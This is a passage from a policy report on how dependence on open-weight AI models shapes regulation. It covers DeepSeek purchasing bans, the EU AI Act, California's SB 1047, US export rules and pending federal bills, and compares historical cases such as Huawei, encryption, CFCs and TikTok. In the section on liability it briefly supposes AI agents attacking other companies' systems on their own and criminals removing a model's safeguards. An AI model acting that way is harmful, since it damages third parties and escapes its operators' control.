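The dispute is also an imperfect test of the "safe now, dangerous later" position because so much of it concerned China. Officials worried about distillation, data and reliance on a rival as well as dangerous capabilities. A rule based on capability would have covered dangerous American models and spared harmless Chinese ones, but the proposals in Washington mostly did neither. Companies that opposed a ban on Kimi might accept a limit on any model that could help someone make a pathogen, while politicians who wanted the ban might object to applying that limit to Amazon.

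Dependence was therefore probably one of several factors that discouraged a wider ban, and the administration might well have held back without it. It may matter less in future disputes over Chinese models if American companies offer good replacements. Reflection AI, an American startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open model, Beam, in early October, and Amazon's Ergo has since attracted substantial traffic. Each new alternative makes a ban on Chinese models less disruptive. It also adds to the number of American companies that a general limit on publishing open weights would hurt.

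### Why did limits on government purchasing pass?

Governments began restricting their own use of DeepSeek soon after its R1 model became famous in early 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would ban DeepSeek and other Chinese models from state devices. The federal Commerce Department and the Navy also told their staff not to use DeepSeek. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Defence Department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

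The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated its order for civilian agencies July 24, 2026, the same day as the Nvidia and Microsoft letter, but did not publish it in the Federal Register until October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) notes that the order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

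DHS already had a clear legal route for excluding suppliers under a 2018 procurement law. A federal council reviews suppliers that may threaten national security and recommends which to exclude. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS can then order a supplier's exclusion from civilian agencies, while the Defence Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for their own parts of government. Such an order largely avoids the free-speech and import problems of a general ban because it does not stop anyone outside government from using the product.

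The order also had few obvious opponents. Several agencies had banned DeepSeek long before, and the rest could choose from many American suppliers. Private companies could keep using DeepSeek's models for customers outside the government. A contractor that had built a federal product on DeepSeek would have to replace that part, but might hesitate to defend a Chinese supplier in public while competing for federal work.

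China objected to the order but could not prevent it. According to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The administration evidently thought a narrow ban was worth this protest, but it may not have thought the same of a ban across the whole economy.

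DHS warned that DeepSeek's technology could track users and transfer sensitive data to China. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also lists possible malware. The danger to data is greatest when an official uses DeepSeek's own app or online service. An agency that ran the weights on an isolated server would avoid most of that danger, although it might still worry about hidden flaws in the model. The government's reasons had little to do with how capable the models were, so the order is a precedent for excluding an untrusted supplier, not for restricting a model because it could help someone carry out an attack.

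These limits may have passed because governments acted early, while few of their own systems relied on DeepSeek. But the limits were also narrow and had clear legal authority, which might have been enough for them to pass. Two proposals before Congress could help separate these explanations, because they would cover models that American companies use more heavily.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on October 1. It would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill would apply to the Defence Department and names ten developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, so a contractor could not avoid the ban by fine-tuning and renaming Qwen. Zhou expects such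 rules to discourage some companies from using Chinese models even in their non-government work, since it may be simpler to keep one system than two.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress had not enacted either by early December. If contractors persuade lawmakers to drop Alibaba from the list, or to exempt products already built on Qwen, that would be much better evidence of dependence than the July letters. If the full list passes with little resistance, even fairly widespread use of a model may not protect it from a purchasing ban.

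## How have supporters of open models changed proposed laws?

Supporters of open models won concessions from lawmakers in Europe in 2023 and in California in 2024, when few businesses relied on the models. The US Commerce Department left published weights out of an export rule in January 2025. By December 2026, far more businesses used open models, yet two of the three main AI proposals in Congress were stricter than both the California measure and the export rule.

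### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. Its text exempted most open-source AI components but not "foundation models", its term for large models that can perform many tasks. A company that published such a model's weights would have had to test it, reduce foreseeable risks, document it and register it in an EU database, just as the developer of a closed model would.

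In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face and several non-profit groups asked for lighter duties for open developers. GitHub and Hugging Face make money from platforms where people share code and models, and EleutherAI, one of the non-profits, publishes its own models.

The more powerful objection came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which stalled the negotiations in November 2023 by opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed mandatory codes of conduct for developers instead, with no penalties at first.

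France had a promising company to protect in Mistral AI, which started in April 2023 and published its first open model in late September, about six weeks before the three governments objected. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products built with AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Germany's closest equivalent, Aleph Alpha, mainly sold closed models, so the German government was probably more concerned about its AI industry than about open weights.

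Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Under the final Act, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

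Small open developers therefore did better than they would have under Parliament's text, but the three governments did not get their main demand. The threshold was also generous at first. The Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both closed models. Then in July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, almost four times the threshold. The stricter rules then covered a leading open model without any new legislation.

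The Act does not forbid publishing weights, even above the threshold. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

Businesses that fine-tune open models have little reason to fight these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than an ordinary business would use.

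There is fairly good but indirect evidence that Mistral and its supporters influenced the EU AI Act. The French government's position closely matched Mistral's interests, and the negotiations changed course after France objected. But GitHub and Hugging Face had asked for lighter rules months earlier, and negotiators were already discussing separate tiers for larger and smaller models, so open developers might have won an exemption without Mistral's influence.

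Mistral also had an interest in closed models. In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the compromise, it launched its best model, Mistral Large, without releasing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. It also seems that Mistral could accept the compromise, since in July 2025 it agreed to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

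The exemption has proved stable so far. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and would not change its treatment of open models.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was probably the closest an American legislature has come to writing the "safe now, dangerous later" position into law. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Wiener later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 38% of the threshold number of operations. The bill would therefore not have applied to the open models that businesses were already using.

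In its final form, the bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. A developer could still have published the weights of a very large model, but only if it had good reason to think they would not help someone cause a disaster.

Two requirements in the original bill particularly worried open developers. Developers would have to be able to shut down a covered model, including copies and versions derived from it, and critics took this to cover copies on strangers' computers. Developers would also have to account for what other people might do with a modified version. Meta argued that this would expose open developers to liability they could not bear.

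Much of the opposition came from companies with a direct interest in open models, including Meta, which published Llama, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Mistral. Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 startups, many of which hoped to build on models they could not afford to train. Some academics also objected. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, feared that the bill would deprive researchers of open models.

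Wiener changed both parts of the bill. By June, the shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. By August, anyone who used a large amount of computing power and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would be responsible for the new version.

The amendment shifted responsibility for expensive modifications to whoever made them, but it didn't do this for the cheap modifications that make open weights hard to control. Suppose a company spent $200 million training a model and published the weights. If a second company spent $12 million turning it into a hacking tool, and used enough computing power, the second company would be responsible. If a criminal spent $2,000 removing the safeguards, the original developer would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this sort of misuse.

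Other amendments came from Anthropic, a closed developer, which asked Wiener to drop plans for a new state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener largely agreed. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even after these changes. Supporters of open models were only part of the opposition, so they were not responsible for every concession.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The message did not mention open weights, but less than two weeks earlier he had said at a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect on the open-source community.

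The evidence that open developers influenced the text of the bill is strong, because the amendments addressed their specific complaints. Their influence on the veto is less certain. Newsom evidently heard their argument, but he also heard from closed developers, investors and members of Congress.

A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. Large developers must report serious incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but the law has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. It requires developers to protect only unreleased weights from theft, so they can still publish a model's weights. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California with New York and Illinois, which have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California carries out SB 53 will affect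 AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

These laws give officials information that could help them identify a dangerous open model, but officials would generally need another law to stop its release.

### The January 2025 export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first American export controls on model weights on January 15, 2025, in the Biden administration's last week. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

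BIS excluded all published weights, writing that the economic and social benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". Like NTIA's "at this time" six months earlier, the word "currently" left room for a later change. BIS also gave up little control at first, since the largest well-known open models were still below the threshold.

BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer would have no reason to steal weights if better ones were available for free. This exclusion would have become more important over time. Suppose the rule covered three closed models that scored 60, 70 and 80 on some measure of capability. If a developer then published an open model that scored 75, the rule would no longer cover the two weaker closed models.

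Each open release could therefore have narrowed the controls on closed models, which is a regulatory version of the rising baseline problem. If the lag is three months, as Raschka estimates, then by December 2026 the rule would have covered only a few closed models, most of them very recent.

The rule also exempted companies' private adaptations of open models from the controls if the extra training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original computing power, whichever was higher. For example, a company could add 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training to a published model that took 2 × 10²⁶ and still export the result without a licence. Almost every business that fine-tuned an open model would have qualified.

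Nvidia and Oracle were among the rule's most prominent opponents. They mainly objected to its limits on chips and computing capacity abroad, which threatened their sales. The rule did not limit the publication of open models, so open developers had less reason to object.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries that faced limits on chip imports. There is little sign that the controls on closed weights, let alone open ones, had much to do with the decision.

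Supporters of open models may have had more influence over the original exclusion, although the evidence that their lobbying produced it is weak. Many of them had sent comments to NTIA in 2024, and BIS reached a similar conclusion about the benefits of openness. But American export law already treated published technology differently from private technology, and officials may also have had First Amendment concerns. BIS issued the rule without publishing a draft, so there is no earlier public version to show whether it ever planned to control open weights.

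### The FRONTIER Act

By December 2026, members of Congress had produced three major proposals for regulating the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details below come from the July text.

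The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, allows developers to publish weights. But if a company has been selling access to such a model and later releases the weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company must also publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time the weights come out.

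The duty to protect weights from theft covers only "nonpublic" ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require developers to protect weights and systems from unauthorised access. Without an exception for published weights, such a rule could amount to an accidental ban on open release.

The Commerce Secretary could stop a release by emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a single incident that causes at least $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

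This procedure suits closed models better than open ones. A developer can switch off a closed model for 90 days while fixing a problem. An order against open weights would work only if it came before publication, and the government would have to keep renewing it for as long as the weights were dangerous. If the orders ran one after another, keeping a model unpublished for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. If the government failed to renew even once, the developer could publish the weights, and publication can't be undone.

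The orders would apply only to "frontier developers", the companies that train these models. If a hosting company such as Together AI had never trained one itself, it could apparently keep serving an open model after the government ordered the model's developer to stop.

The July text is less clear about companies that modify open models. Its threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose Amazon uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a hospital then fine-tunes its own copy with 10²¹ more. If the hospital counts only its own work, it is far below the threshold. If it must include Amazon's, it may become a frontier developer and have to publish its own report. Commerce would have to write rules on what counts as a substantial modification, but the sponsors could settle this point more simply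 in the bill.

Two other definitions affect how the government would weigh the risks of an open release. The sponsors excluded from "catastrophic risk" any information that people can already get from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore argue that information is already available in a textbook, but not that it is available from another model such as Kimi. This would partly prevent the rising baseline problem. The sponsors were not entirely consistent, however, because another part of the definition covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a published model is publicly available.

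The other definition favours popular models. The largest developers would need independent organisations to check that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If hospitals and businesses were waiting for the next version of an open model, its developer could count what they stood to gain among those benefits. Dependence would then help justify a release even if nobody lobbied for it.

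The July letters cannot explain this fairly lenient treatment of open weights, because the text is dated July 22, the same day as the startups' letter and two days before the one from Nvidia and Microsoft. Supporters of open models may have influenced the sponsors earlier, but there is no public record of a stricter draft that they persuaded Obernolte and Trahan to abandon.

### MONITOR, SAFE and the case against them

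The other two proposals give the government a larger role before a model is released. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Maloy is a Republican,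 which makes SAFE the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

Supporters of open models mainly object that licensing and liability could end the open release of leading models without formally banning it. A regulator has to consider what a model can do after other people have removed its safeguards. If the model could then help with a serious cyberattack, the developer may be able to get approval for a closed service but not for open weights.

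Liability could have a similar effect. Suppose 10,000 businesses run their own copies of an open model as an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of breaking into someone else's system and causing $10 million in damage. The developer's expected liability is $1 million a year. If ten times as many businesses run the model, that rises to $10 million, even though the developer may earn nothing from most of the copies. A closed developer faces the same risk per user, but it collects fees from every user and can fix or withdraw a faulty model.

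The Techdirt writer Mike Masnick made a related complaint in July about the rules Anthropic favours. His headline accused the company of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that made them good.

The objection is plausible for the most dangerous models, but it depends on regulators and courts applying the rules strictly. A licensing body could approve most open releases quickly, as China proposes to do with automatic licences. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, SAFE's liability rule concerns actions that nobody intended, so it would cover an agent that attacked another company on its own but might not cover a criminal who deliberately used a model for an attack. The most important detail for open developers is whether they would remain liable after someone else had fine-tuned the model. California's $10 million rule was one attempt to settle this.

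The sponsors had not answered the objection when they released their outline on November 19. They do not mention open weights in their statements in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so supporters of open models can ask for changes.

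Even if Congress passed SAFE quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If it passed in March 2027, it would mostly apply from September 2028. Moonshot has recently published about one major release every six months, and at that pace it could publish three more flagship models during those 18 months.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The senators had not published the text by mid-September. The bill would cover the most capable models, which at that point belonged to Google, Anthropic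 and OpenAI. If the final definition included only the leading models at any given time, an open model a few months behind them might not be covered, even if it was more dangerous than any model available when Congress passed the law.

### Did resistance grow as more people used open models?

Opposition to restrictions was already effective when few people depended on open models. Mistral had been publishing models for only weeks when France objected to the AI Act. SB 1047 covered no open model then in use, yet open developers and their investors won two significant amendments and may have contributed to the veto. Most of these opponents were protecting future profits, research or the principle of open release. A government that had tried to restrict open weights in 2023 would have faced many of the same opponents.

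Use of open models has grown enormously since then, at least among developers who send their traffic through OpenRouter. Use among businesses as a whole has been less consistent. Menlo Ventures found that open models had the same share in 2026 as in 2024, although businesses' total use of AI rose sharply over that period.

American proposals have become stricter since SB 1047. If growing dependence were the main influence on lawmakers, the proposals should have become more lenient. Lawmakers now have better evidence of danger, including models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and voters are more worried about AI. These pressures may have grown faster than the opposition. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one, and SB 1047 was at its strictest before its opponents had organised.

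The opposition seems to have become broader. In 2023 and 2024, model developers, sharing platforms, investors and startups led most of it. The July 2026 letter from Nvidia and Microsoft also had support from DoorDash, Uber and other companies that use models in products unrelated to AI. This would be expected if dependence was creating new opponents of restriction, but those companies were responding to a possible ban on Chinese models. Their response to MONITOR and SAFE will be a better test, because both would affect future releases and neither singles out Chinese developers. If these companies ask for exemptions for systems they have already built, dependence is probably affecting the legislation. If Meta, Nvidia and the venture capitalists do most of the lobbying again, the opposition will have changed little since 2024.

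## Have governments restricted other technologies after people came to depend on them?

Governments have restricted several technologies that people already depended on, with mixed results. Countries ended almost all production of ozone-damaging chemicals, although most refrigerators and air conditioners needed them. The United States is removing Chinese equipment from its rural phone networks, but the work is years behind schedule. After long delays, the US government forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell most of the app's American business. It also gave up most of its export controls on encryption software, the technology most like open weights of these four.

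### Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural networks

American officials feared that China could use equipment from Huawei and ZTE to spy on phone networks or shut them down. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided this equipment, but many small rural ones had bought it because it was cheap. In March 2020 Congress created a programme to pay them to remove it and install replacements from companies such as Ericsson and Nokia. PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* notes that only providers with 10 million or fewer customers can receive the money.

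Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. This covered less than 40% of the carriers' approved costs, which came to $4.98 billion according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Carriers could not switch off their old equipment until the new equipment worked. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Most carriers received their first share in May 2025 and had a year to finish.

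Carriers had completed 13 of the 126 main projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). This progress suggests that a lack of money had caused much of the delay, although the May 2026 deadline probably also hurried the carriers. Most carriers that missed the deadline received extensions. In their latest updates, 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% reported a shortage of workers, and 11% reported problems with permits or site access.

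The carriers mostly asked for more money rather than permission to keep the equipment. Huawei sued over an FCC rule that stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on its products, and lost in 2021. Dependence therefore made the restriction slow and expensive, but it did not create political opposition strong enough to defeat it. The government could also afford to pay. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) explains that the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies.

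Congress did all this without a visible disaster. Sharma, who compares China's AI and telecommunications strategies, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and required a licence to export them because officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. It did not restrict the use of encryption at home. The export controls began long before ordinary businesses needed encryption, so this case shows what can happen to an early restriction when demand grows later.

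In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) judge that US export controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years. This is a significant concession, because both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and opposed the controls. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the same weak encryption everywhere, including in the United States.

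From 1992, companies could get quick approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in eight days with an $83,000 computer that could have tested every possible key in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed up to 2,700 years to break a 56-bit key. By the late 1990s, customers wanted 128-bit keys.

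Banks had little reason to complain, because the government let them use much stronger encryption for financial transactions. Banks were the main customers for encryption when officials created that exemption. But the exemption did not help the many other businesses that wanted to sell online a few years later.

Software companies, privacy groups and researchers led the opposition to US export controls on encryption. In 1996 the National Research Council found that encryption was not yet widely used in the United States or abroad, so the companies mainly feared losing future sales to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. An industry coalition that opposed the controls helped fund the survey, and the count does not show how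 many people used the products. But one German company, Brokat, had won half of the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers could.

The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country after a technical review. Officials kept some control over sales to foreign governments, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records that they approved 842 licence applications in the 2000 financial year and denied nine.

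Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat mainly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption and made software harder to control. They also give several reasons that have little to do with dependence:

- Programmers around the world could add encryption to open-source software, whoever had written the original.
- The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, which needed to be secure.
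- Courts might have struck down the controls. MIT's publisher had printed the source code of an encryption program as a book, and the government did not challenge it. A graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, then won two rulings that the controls violated his freedom of speech.
- Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

Congress was also considering a bill to relax the controls. Five House committees had approved versions of it by 1999, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* points out that two were much more restrictive than the others. The administration changed the rules before the full House could vote.

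An early restriction on open weights might therefore not last, because businesses that have never used a technology can still campaign for it once they see how much they could earn from it.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam packaging and electronics. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, but did not restrict the other uses.

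DuPont, the leading producer, made a "safe now, dangerous later" promise in 1975, when it advertised in The New York Times that it would stop making the offending chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they caused a health hazard through ozone loss. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's hostile account of the company, DuPont's chairman told a trade magazine a few weeks later that the ozone theory was "a load of rubbish". In 1980 DuPont helped form an industry alliance that campaigned against further regulation.

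In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, acting on a promise it had made 13 years earlier.

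The substitutes were only partly ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont was already selling substitutes for use in foam packaging and electronics cleaning, but that company officials thought alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. DuPont also stood to gain from a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year, and DuPont was the leader in developing replacements. A ban would force its customers to buy newer and probably more profitable chemicals.

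DuPont still resisted a quicker timetable. In January 1990 testimony collected by the Cry Wolf Project, it said that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Governments then brought the deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995, six months before the date DuPont had warned about.

The CFC phase-out was expensive. Ben Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, written for a think tank that opposed it, argued that manufacturers were rushing untested systems into use at consumers' expense. But some owners of newer large air-conditioning units recovered part of the cost through lower electricity use. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, an American government account, estimates that these units were saving their owners $480 million a year by 2000.

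Governments eased the transition in two ways. They let owners keep running their old machines, and more than half of the large air-conditioning units in American buildings had still not been converted or replaced by 2000. They also helped poorer countries through a Multilateral Fund, which WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. The United States taxed new CFCs from 1990 at about twice their price, roughly tripling what customers paid, but exempted recycled ones. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout* gives the tax rates.

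Demand for CFCs continued because old machines still needed them, and by 1994 American officials were investigating smuggling, according to ACHR News' *Glancing back CFCs go to Washington*. Countries have nevertheless phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around the middle of this century, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

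The 1987 agreement would not have achieved this on its own. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial solution and argues that industries that used CFCs, as well as those that made them, became important in the later move to a full phase-out. This suggests that users can help carry out a restriction once they can buy a substitute.

### The forced sale of TikTok

Officials worried that the Chinese government could use ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. After courts blocked President Trump's restrictions in 2020, Congress passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the American business. TikTok had over 170 million American users, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

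TikTok, ByteDance and two groups of users challenged the law in court and lost. Users could have moved to similar services from Instagram and YouTube, though popular creators would have had to rebuild their audiences. The law also let TikTok keep operating under a new owner, in which case no one would have had to move.

Congress's TikTok law applied to app stores and hosting companies, not individual users. The government could seek up to $5,000 for each user affected by a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. In theory, a company that kept TikTok running for all 170 million users could have owed $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores when the law took effect on January 19, 2025, but restored it the following month after the administration assured them that it would not penalise them.

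Trump returned to office on January 20 and immediately delayed enforcement of the TikTok law for 75 days, according to MTSU's *TikTok v. Garland*. The law permitted one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. He kept postponing enforcement for a year.

TikTok's sale closed on January 22, 2026. By then 200 million Americans and 7.5 million businesses used the app, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), so it had apparently gained users while its ban was officially in force. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the company will license TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrain it on American data. The law had required an end to any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, but it let the president decide whether a sale qualified.

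TikTok's popularity protected it only partially at best. It did not stop Congress from passing the law or the Supreme Court from upholding it, but it may have discouraged Trump from enforcing it. He had other reasons to wait, since he was negotiating the sale with the Chinese government and wanted American investors to buy the business. If popularity did matter, it mattered after the law had passed, when one official could decide not to enforce it.

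### Which conditions went with success?

| | Huawei and ZTE | Encryption exports | CFCs | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use at the time** | Small carriers, with 126 main projects | Not yet widespread in 1996 | $2.7 billion market in 1988 | Over 170 million Americans in 2024 |
| **Main opponents** | Huawei, while carriers mostly sought money | Software companies, privacy groups, researchers | Chemical companies | TikTok, ByteDance, some users |
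| **Ready substitute** | Yes, with delivery delays | Only weak encryption, or foreign products | For some uses | Other apps, or TikTok under a new owner |
| **Few points of control** | Yes, carriers that needed federal money | At first, but not after open source spread | Yes, a few large producers | Yes, app stores and hosts |
| **Compensation or time** | $4.98 billion available by 2025 | No payments | About eight years, and aid to poorer countries | 270 days, then a year of delays |
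| **Visible harm** | No confirmed espionage | Little that the public could see | Ozone hole | Mostly a future risk |
| **Existing uses exempt** | No | Domestic use and banking | Yes, old machines | No, unless ByteDance sold |
| **Result** | 53 projects finished by June 2026 | Mostly abandoned in 2000 | 99% phased out | Sold in 2026, with ByteDance keeping 19.9% |

CFCs met nearly all of the conditions, and by 1999 encryption met very few. That fits the idea that the conditions matter, but it does not show which matters most. Huawei and TikTok are more useful for that question. Congress acted against Huawei although no harm was visible, so a government may not need a disaster to act if it can pay the people who would lose from the restriction. TikTok had only a few points of control, and they worked within a day, but the president chose not to keep using them.

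The Huawei case also suggests that a restriction is much easier to carry out if it exempts existing uses. Removing equipment that carriers had already installed was the expensive part. When the FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale in 2022, it did not need a multibillion-dollar fund to replace what customers already owned.

Four cases cannot support a general rule. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most four of them. Because the cases were chosen to include both successes and failures, they also cannot show how often restrictions succeed. The comparison leaves out technologies that people depended on so heavily that no government tried to restrict them, which may be where dependence has its strongest effect. Whether a restriction succeeded can also depend on which aim it is judged against. TikTok counts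 as a success if the aim was American ownership, but probably as a failure if the aim was to end ByteDance's involvement.

### Which conditions do open models meet?

Open weights last longer without a supplier than the other products do. A phone network needs spare parts and software updates, an air conditioner that leaks needs more refrigerant, and TikTok needs servers. A government can therefore end the use of these products by cutting off the supply, but it cannot do this with weights that people have already downloaded.

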